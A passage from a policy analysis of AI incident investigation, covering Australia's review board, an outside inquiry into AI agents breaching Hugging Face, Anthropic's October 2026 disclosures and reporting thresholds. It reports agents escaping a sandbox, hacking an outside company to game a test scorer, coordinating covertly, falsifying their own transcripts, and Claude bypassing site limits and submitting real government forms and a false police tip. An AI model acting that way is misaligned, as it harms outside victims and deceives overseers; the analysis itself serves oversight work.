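The chair must leave out national security information if publishing it "could" do harm, and may not weigh that risk against the public's interest in knowing. But the chair must leave out commercial information only if disclosing it would be unreasonable, and so can publish a trade secret when other companies badly need it to protect themselves. An AI board could sensibly copy this distinction, since frontier developers may regard nearly everything about their models as commercially sensitive.

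The list has no separate category for technical details that would help someone repeat an attack. The chair could remove instructions for breaking a model's safeguards if they threatened national security or someone's life. A method useful only for ordinary fraud might not qualify, unless the company had treated it as confidential. An AI statute should cover such material explicitly.

If the chair removes information from the board's report, the board must write a second one, called a protected review report, that contains this information and the reasons for removing it. The minister and the Prime Minister receive both reports. The minister may then share all or part of the protected report with federal or state bodies, companies or individuals, but only to help government bodies deal with a cyber incident, brief ministers or support the work of intelligence agencies.

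The law does not expressly permit sharing the report to prevent a similar incident at another company, though that is probably the best reason to share it. The minister might get around this by sending the report to the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also advises the public on cyber security.

Readers of the public version can do little to check the redactions. The reasons for them are in the protected report, which the Act does not require anyone to send to Parliament or to an independent reviewer. Readers have to trust the judgement of the chair, whom the minister appoints.

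### A slow start, and an AI incident

Part 5 took effect by 29 May 2025, but the board had no members then. Cyber Daily's *Federal Government begins search for Cyber Incident Review Board members* (2025) reported that Home Affairs was still looking for candidates at the end of September. UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026) dates the appointments to about May 2026, a year after Part 5 took effect and 18 months after the Act became law. In the US, the CSRB started work nine months after President Biden signed the order creating it.

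No review appears to have begun by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how candid companies will be or how much the chair will redact. A parliamentary committee may review the Act after 1 December 2027, but the board may have completed few cases by then.

In September, CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The breach was an obvious candidate for the board to review because it seems to meet at least two of the board's criteria. The method was novel, and the public had good reason to be concerned.

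The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which covers what happened at Services Australia, the agency affected, and how well the government was prepared for such events. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Officials will consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour by AI systems and cyber incidents involving AI agents, but the review created no new reporting duty.

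A departmental review is quick and can draw on government records that the board has no power to demand. But the incident involved a weakness in a public agency's website as well as a foreign company's model, so one part of the government was judging another. The board could have demanded documents from OpenAI and would have had to publish its findings. Any board member could still refer the incident for review, although the minister would have to approve the terms of reference.

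The statute protects the board against some of what happened to the CSRB. A minister cannot abolish it without Parliament, and dismissing every member in a single memo would be hard to justify under the current rules. But a minister could still stop an inquiry without dismissing anyone, by withholding approval of its terms of reference.

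## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach and its outside investigation

Three outside researchers investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation, as there was no review board to do it. They worked quickly and learned a lot, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed the questions in advance and could redact their report.

### How the breach happened

The breach began during an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave the test's tasks to agents, which are AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a closed environment without internet access, but they could install software from an internal service that many agents shared.

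In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents got around the controls on that service and reached the public internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of the server units that process its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one unit to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

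Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It told the public on 16 July. Scientific American quotes the company's statement that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". Hugging Face had no evidence of changes to its public models.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had taken over part of the company's research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, which connected the two cases. OpenAI announced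 its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on the shared software service. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages.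 Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

A review board would want to know who decided to restart the tests and what they had been told. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But its report focuses on technical lessons, and the company is separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

### The terms of the outside investigation

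Within days, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a review with external advisers and a public technical report. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research for a separate analysis of how the models had behaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

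METR published a proposal for such inquiries on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Under the proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic log of cases in which agents clearly defied their developers' intentions, and the most serious cases would get a deeper investigation.

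Two METR employees and one Redwood employee carried out the investigation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains the terms in detail. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

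OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. One was a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised on the shared software service. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

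On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if they made the gaps clear in their report. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling it would take too long.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators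 could check, and invited them back. The investigators estimated that this final collection covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The findings changed after the investigators' third visit, when they learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back after the second visit, but nobody could have made it do so.

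### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

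Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that they went to great lengths to get the solutions to the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

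The two explanations call for different remedies. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could store them more securely. If impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat, OpenAI also needs to find and remove those tasks, and to train models to give up when a task cannot be done honestly.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, but joined in anyway. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which went on to alert anyone.

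At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of an agent's actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning about falsification nearly always concerned deceiving the scorer, and evidence that they tried to hide from people was rare and weak. But the investigators could not rule out better-hidden tampering.

It was also a weakness that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. Three people could not have read more than a thousand transcripts in six days when many ran to millions of words. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. A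 public board would face the same volume of records and would need the money and computing power to analyse them with more than one model, including at least one that played no part in the incident.

The findings also affect what a board's mandate should cover. OpenAI's September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, explained that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. A board limited to cyber security might have traced the route into Hugging Face and recommended stronger barriers without asking why the agents were looking for a way out.

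### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal, but the agreed list left out three others from that proposal: whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards,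 its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them. The NTSB examined both kinds of question after the Washington collision.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. It reviewed several drafts and commented on their structure, emphasis and tone as well as their facts. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text did not acknowledge, and they stated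 that it had not.

*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* is unflattering to OpenAI, describes its own gaps at length and corrects the company's first account of the motive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy therefore went too far in arguing that OpenAI's "broad editorial control" meant nobody should call the report independent. But the investigators did admit knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. A board that could open a case without an invitation would have less reason to worry about this.

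Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The limits on scope are the more serious ones, because OpenAI helped choose the period and questions the investigation covered. There is little sign that it hid anything important about either.

### The case for a federal investigator

Several groups had called for an official inquiry before the METR report came out on 26 August. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reported that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had asked the administration for an independent investigation with outside auditors. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called on Congress to open its own investigation. California's reporting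 law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, made the most developed argument for a federal investigator. Their first article, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), was mainly about reporting. It listed what the public still needed to know, including what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether similar incidents should have warned it, and how it would make future tests safe. Arnold and Llerena argued that authorities often can't specify in advance what they will need to know, so they need powers to investigate afterwards as well as reporting rules.

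A month later, many of those questions had been answered. Outside investigators had established which models took part and what their instructions were, but the public relied mostly on OpenAI's own account of detection, earlier warnings and future safeguards.

In September Arnold and Llerena called for a new federal body in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes. They wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that the only people known to have examined it did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". The new body would be modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony and the staff to examine the AI systems. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR.

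They proposed some limits to protect developers. The body would open an investigation only when a clear trigger was met, and would keep it to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face several overlapping inquiries.

The best reply is that the voluntary investigation worked. The report came out 36 days after OpenAI admitted its models' role, whereas the NTSB took about a year to announce the cause of the Washington collision. The investigators already knew the subject well, and OpenAI's researchers answered their questions during a busy period and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A new federal agency might have spent those weeks hiring staff and arguing with OpenAI's lawyers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the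 breach "a major warning shot" and described how surprising the evidence was, even to someone who works on these risks.

The reply is persuasive about who should investigate but much less so about who should set the terms, since Arnold and Llerena's body could hire the same three people. The comparison of speed also unfairly favours the voluntary inquiry, because the NTSB had to explain the failings of the organisations involved, while METR and Redwood had agreed not to. OpenAI also had strong reasons to cooperate, because another company had already announced the attack and called the police, and much of the industry was asking questions. A developer would be under far less pressure to invite outside investigators after an escape with no outside victim.

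A sensible board would keep the strengths of the voluntary inquiry. It could retain specialists in advance and ask for cooperation first, then use its powers if a company tried to exclude the period before an incident or its managers' decisions from the investigation.

### The evidence an AI investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator should ask for, starting from three kinds of cause. A system factor is a decision made in building the agent, such as how a company trained it. A contextual factor comes from the situation, such as an impossible task or a tool with too many permissions. A cognitive error is a visible failure in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an instruction. Most incidents involve a chain of these, and testing each link requires three types of evidence.

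**Activity logs** record everything that goes into and comes out of an agent, including its instructions, written reasoning and actions, and the time of each action. They should also cover the surrounding software, such as filters meant to block dangerous requests. Written reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. METR and Redwood relied almost entirely on activity logs, but their transcripts gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 actions, and the investigators had to estimate the rest.

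**System documentation and access** covers how the company built the agent, what changed between versions, and the ability to rerun the same version under the same conditions. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could rerun it on the company's premises or through a special connection. Here, such access would have let investigators give the main model solvable tasks and see whether it still tried to escape. They had no access to that model, and OpenAI redacted some information about its training.

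**Information about tools** includes which tools an agent could use, what permissions it had, and what state each tool was in before and after the incident. The shared software service was the crucial tool in this breach. OpenAI explained in its report how the agents abused it, but the outside investigators had no direct access to the service and saw only the records OpenAI copied for them.

### What a subpoena could recover

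Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August and announced it on the 24th (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena gives a good idea of what legal compulsion can obtain. It followed a letter in which 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to keep all potentially relevant documents and data (State attorneys general, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). MLex reported the letter on 4 August (*US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

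Several of the 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover what METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out. OpenAI must describe the safety measures around the test and produce everything about how it discovered the intrusion. It must name every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing and provide the related documents, along with records of other incidents in which its models broke into computer systems. If a document no longer exists, the company must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why.

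A board with the same power could therefore get most of the existing documentation, the internal messages about the warnings in May and June, and whatever logs the company still had. With more time than METR and Redwood had, it might also get the missing timestamps. Testimony would fill some of the gaps, since engineers could explain decisions that nobody wrote down.

Alabama's inquiry is still no substitute for a board, because its purpose is to find out whether OpenAI broke a consumer protection law against deceptive trade practices. Naming employees who raised concerns may help prove that the company knew of a danger, but it could also frighten those employees. A board would need the same information, but it would also need to protect witnesses more fully than the NTSB and Australian statutes do.

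Legal privilege could prevent a review board from seeing some of the best analysis. OpenAI's lawyers retained the security company CrowdStrike to help with the response, so OpenAI may be able to claim privilege over some of CrowdStrike's work. Alabama's subpoena lets OpenAI withhold privileged documents if it lists them and gives its reasons. A board could still demand the underlying logs and repeat the analysis.

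A subpoena for documents may not let investigators run a model. Alabama asked for all materials relating to the unreleased model, but its definition of a document was written with letters, recordings and emails in mind, and OpenAI could argue that a working copy of the model is not a document. An AI board's statute should therefore explicitly give investigators the power to run models.

### What is lost without a duty to preserve

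Some records of the breach were lost before anyone outside OpenAI could ask for them. The agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent activity. Wijk and colleagues estimated that this erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to delete or edit entries. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out. Companies should therefore store the logs of high-risk tests where the agents under test can't reach them.

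Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected systems. This is normal after a break-in, and delaying it could have let the agents back in. But wiping a machine erases its state, so the law should require a copy to be made first, without delaying the repair.

Routine deletion is probably the biggest danger. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default for customer data as a reasonable model. The same limit would have been too short for OpenAI's internal tests. By 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, OpenAI would already have deleted the records from May that showed how the agents first learned to communicate.

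Keeping conversations for longer would harm customers' privacy, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no data. Keeping records of internal tests raises much less of a privacy problem because no customer is involved. A frontier developer can afford to store millions of words per agent. It would be reasonable to keep records of tests of dangerous abilities for at least a year, and the developer should keep a working copy of the model for as long.

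The law must also say when the duty to save everything begins. American companies must generally preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but on 27 June the staff on call at OpenAI thought the test could safely continue and had little reason to expect one. A duty that began when the company recognised an "incident" would have the same weakness. Congress could instead tie the duty to specific events, such as an agent gaining administrator access without permission or reaching the internet from a closed test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to start saving its records in May, seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

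## Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 and the choice of incidents

The Hugging Face breach would have been an easy choice for a review board, because the attack method was new and the victim was an outside company. Most AI incidents are harder to rank. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a group of incidents that did almost no harm, although some involved US government websites. A board with few staff would have had to decide whether they were worth investigating.

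### The visa forms and the police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows more about two cases because the agencies involved gave their own accounts.

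In the visa case, Anthropic wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a State Department official said staff had processed none of them and the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

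The police case came from a different test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives.

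Neither agency noticed anything wrong. Anthropic discovered both cases in late September, during a review of its models' activity that it had begun in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). It told the police on 7 October and the State Department the next day, more than four months after the first visa application.

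The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time, but after finding out it took at least a week to tell the police. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened that week but not the earlier delay, because such deadlines usually run from discovery.

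Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude, when it cannot complete a task, works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training in response and, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cutoff should prevent a repeat of both cases while it lasts, but it does not apply to other developers that test their models on live websites.

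Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, which seems fair, but it can take little credit for that because the police site's spam handling stopped the tip. If a more convincing tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on it or questioned someone who had nothing to do with the killing.

### Selecting by harm

A fixed harm threshold shields a board from political pressure, but California's SB 53 shows how much it can leave out. The law governs reporting rather than investigation, though a board could use the same list to choose its cases. Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

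- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
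- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois have passed laws that use the same definition and take effect at the start of 2027. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the other two states allow 72 hours. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

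California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The law's wording suggests this was because only its deception clause could have applied, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The test was not meant to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. The later finding that agents had falsified some of their records only slightly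 strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI, since they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what that implies about future risk, without the information a report is supposed to provide. The objection applies even more strongly to a board. If the law required proof of deception before the board could open a case, the board would have to do part of its investigation without an open case.

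A threshold based on harm alone is simpler, but a company can still influence the result. The company usually makes the first estimate of the damage, and it can argue that human error or the victim's weak security caused most of it. Even before any incident, lobbyists press lawmakers to set the threshold high. The result also depends on luck, because two identical failures can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one victim had a better spam filter.

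The European Union has been less strict in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that the breach may not have been a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

### GovAI's case for near misses and internal tests

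GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that existing rules don't reliably reveal serious failures. The public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents broke into. We can't rely on those sources to bring incidents to public attention. In the visa case, for example, the State Department would probably still not know about the incident if Anthropic had not looked.

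The argument for including internal tests is especially strong because the visa forms, the police tip and the Hugging Face breach all came from tests. A law limited to products on sale would not have covered any of them. Arnold and Llerena add that companies' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

GovAI makes five other recommendations:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
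- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
- rules on which data frontier developers must preserve
- trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, to encourage early and candid reports
- plans from developers to fix failures, with checks on whether they carry them out, and a way to share the lessons across the industry

The words "sufficiently serious" leave open which events a board should investigate, a decision it would face every week. GovAI's proposal would bring many more events to the board's attention, but someone would still have to choose among them.

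In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary federal guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls that limit its task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not depend on harm, so an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

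The definition would be too narrow as a board's whole mandate. It excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and it would also exclude fraud and hacking with AI. It works better as one of several grounds for opening a case.

### Would near misses swamp the board?

One objection to covering near misses is that the board would receive too many reports. AI agents take an enormous number of actions, many of which go slightly wrong, and a board that reads about all of them may overlook the one that matters. A company could also deliberately hide a serious event by reporting it among many trivial ones.

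Figures from Anthropic suggest serious cases are rare enough to manage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as severe.

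All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A board could have covered all four in a single investigation.

The figures are limited because Anthropic decided what counted as severe and its own model did most of the reading. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch that also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. An outside request prompted this discovery, though the company might eventually have found the batch anyway. A board that opens one case may similarly find others that no reporting rule would have caught.

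The objection that near misses would swamp the board applies to investigating them, not to receiving reports. The NTSB gives most of its cases only a brief inquiry, and an AI board could do the same. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a short notice first and the details later, and could group and anonymise some reports. Quarterly summaries would probably be enough for minor events, but a break-in at another organisation should get its own report within days.

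Summarizing incidents as a group can hide a pattern. "Twenty incomplete forms submitted in error" sounds like one small mistake, but the model made it in May and was still making it in August. The summaries should give the number of events, their dates and when the company noticed them.

### Selecting by what a case could teach

Another approach is for the board to choose the incidents it could learn the most from. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend that reporting give priority to information that is unexpected, that reveals advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. They expect these priorities to change, because a surprising event becomes less informative once people understand it well.

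Choosing incidents by novelty suits a small board better than using a harm threshold. It would have picked out the Hugging Face breach immediately, and it lets the board learn from a failure before anyone is hurt. But judging novelty is subjective, and the company usually describes the incident first. The word "persistence" may accurately describe what Claude did, but it also makes a new event sound like one Anthropic already understands.

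A company can also publish a long technical account quickly, which lets officials say there is little left to learn, as Homeland Security did about SolarWinds. The board should therefore judge existing accounts by the questions they leave unanswered, not by their length.

Selecting for novelty also tends to neglect dull failures that keep happening. Hoefer notes that an accident shows investigators what failed once, while near misses can show them what nearly fails repeatedly. A board that investigated only novel incidents would examine the first case of an agent submitting a false form to a government website and ignore later cases, however many there were.

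### Referral, and who gets to ask

Australia's board takes cases by referral from the government, victims and its own members. Referral lets the board draw on what other people know, and it gives victims a way to ask for answers. But victims can refer only what they know about. Philadelphia's police could not have referred the false tip in August, because they did not learn of it until October.

Some companies have been slow to tell the people affected. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics website, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for its handling. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

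A company that wanted to avoid a referral could settle quietly with the victim. Many victims would agree, because an investigation might expose their own poor security.

If ministers and officials choose the incidents, an administration could refer the mistakes of a company it dislikes and overlook those of one it favours. It may also care most about incidents in which the government was the victim. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" in response to the visa forms. The force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its statement called this process "not optional" but did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be, according to Curi and colleagues.

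Anthropic considered the October incidents significantly less severe than its four earlier break-ins. The timing has an innocent explanation, since the force was new when Anthropic disclosed the visa forms case. Still, if the force had been able to refer cases to a board, the board might well have reviewed that case before more serious breaches of private companies.

Letting more people refer cases would reduce both problems. They could include outside evaluators and employees of AI companies, who often learn of an incident long before the victim does. The board should remain free to refuse any referral, including one from the White House.

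### Discretion and reasons for saying no

The board could also choose incidents itself, using published factors. The Cyber Safety Review Board's list and the Atlantic Council's proposal both took this form, and the NTSB's choice of road accidents does too, to some extent. Discretion lets a board combine several small incidents, turn down a routine case and act on something nobody foresaw when the law was written.

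This method is also the easiest to abuse quietly, because a broad list of factors can justify almost any choice. Companies would lobby board members, and members might avoid a case that could embarrass the people who appoint them.

Publishing the reasons for each refusal would make this much harder, because people could compare refusals and ask why the board had called one company's break-in routine but investigated a similar one elsewhere. In each notice, the board should give the deciding factors, list any recused members and state what new evidence would lead it to reopen the case. If it declined because someone else was already investigating, it should name that inquiry and say whether the findings would be public. Under such a rule, no one could have treated a classified White House review as a public account of SolarWinds.

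The notice about the police tip could be a paragraph long. The board might explain that the tip did no harm, that Anthropic had suspended live web access for its tests, and that the board would reconsider the incident if another developer reported something similar. Writing the notice would take an employee perhaps a day, far less than an investigation.

The board would have to keep some refusal notices vague for a while, because the details could reveal an unfixed weakness or identify a victim that wanted privacy. It could publish these notices without names and add the details later. It could also report its total number of refusals, so that readers would at least know how many cases it had kept confidential.

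Notices leave a record that Congress can question, though they won't stop a determined board from making excuses. The NTSB already creates such a record by listing each year the required investigations it did not carry out.

### Three events under four rules

The table shows how four rules would apply to the three events if each event had happened within the rule's jurisdiction. The near-miss rule covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or could foreseeably have done so. Except for California's view of the Hugging Face breach, the answers are judgements based on the wording of each rule, not official decisions.

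| Event | California's SB 53 | Australian criteria | Federal definition of a control incident | Near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visa forms | No. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived Anthropic. | Probably not. The form was open to the public, so this may not count as unauthorised access. | Probably yes. The model left a practice task for a live government site. | Yes. Staff could have processed false applications. |
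| Police tip | No, for the same reasons. | Probably not, although the public had reason for concern. | Unclear. The test told the model to carry out tasks on real web pages. | Yes. Detectives could have followed a false lead. |
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California officials. | Yes. The agents broke into another company by novel means. | Yes. The agents escaped a closed test and attacked an outside company. | Yes. It caused actual harm. |

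SB 53 covers none of the three events, while the near-miss rule covers all of them. A board that can carry out only one investigation would get little help from either rule in choosing among the events, though the near-miss rule would at least bring all three to its attention.

The police tip is the oddest case, because Claude may have been doing roughly what its test asked for when it filled in a form on a random website. Anthropic classed the submission as something Claude should not have done, but the test's designers had let it act on live pages. A definition of incidents that covers only disobedient models could miss this kind of failure, in which the developer's instructions are the main problem.

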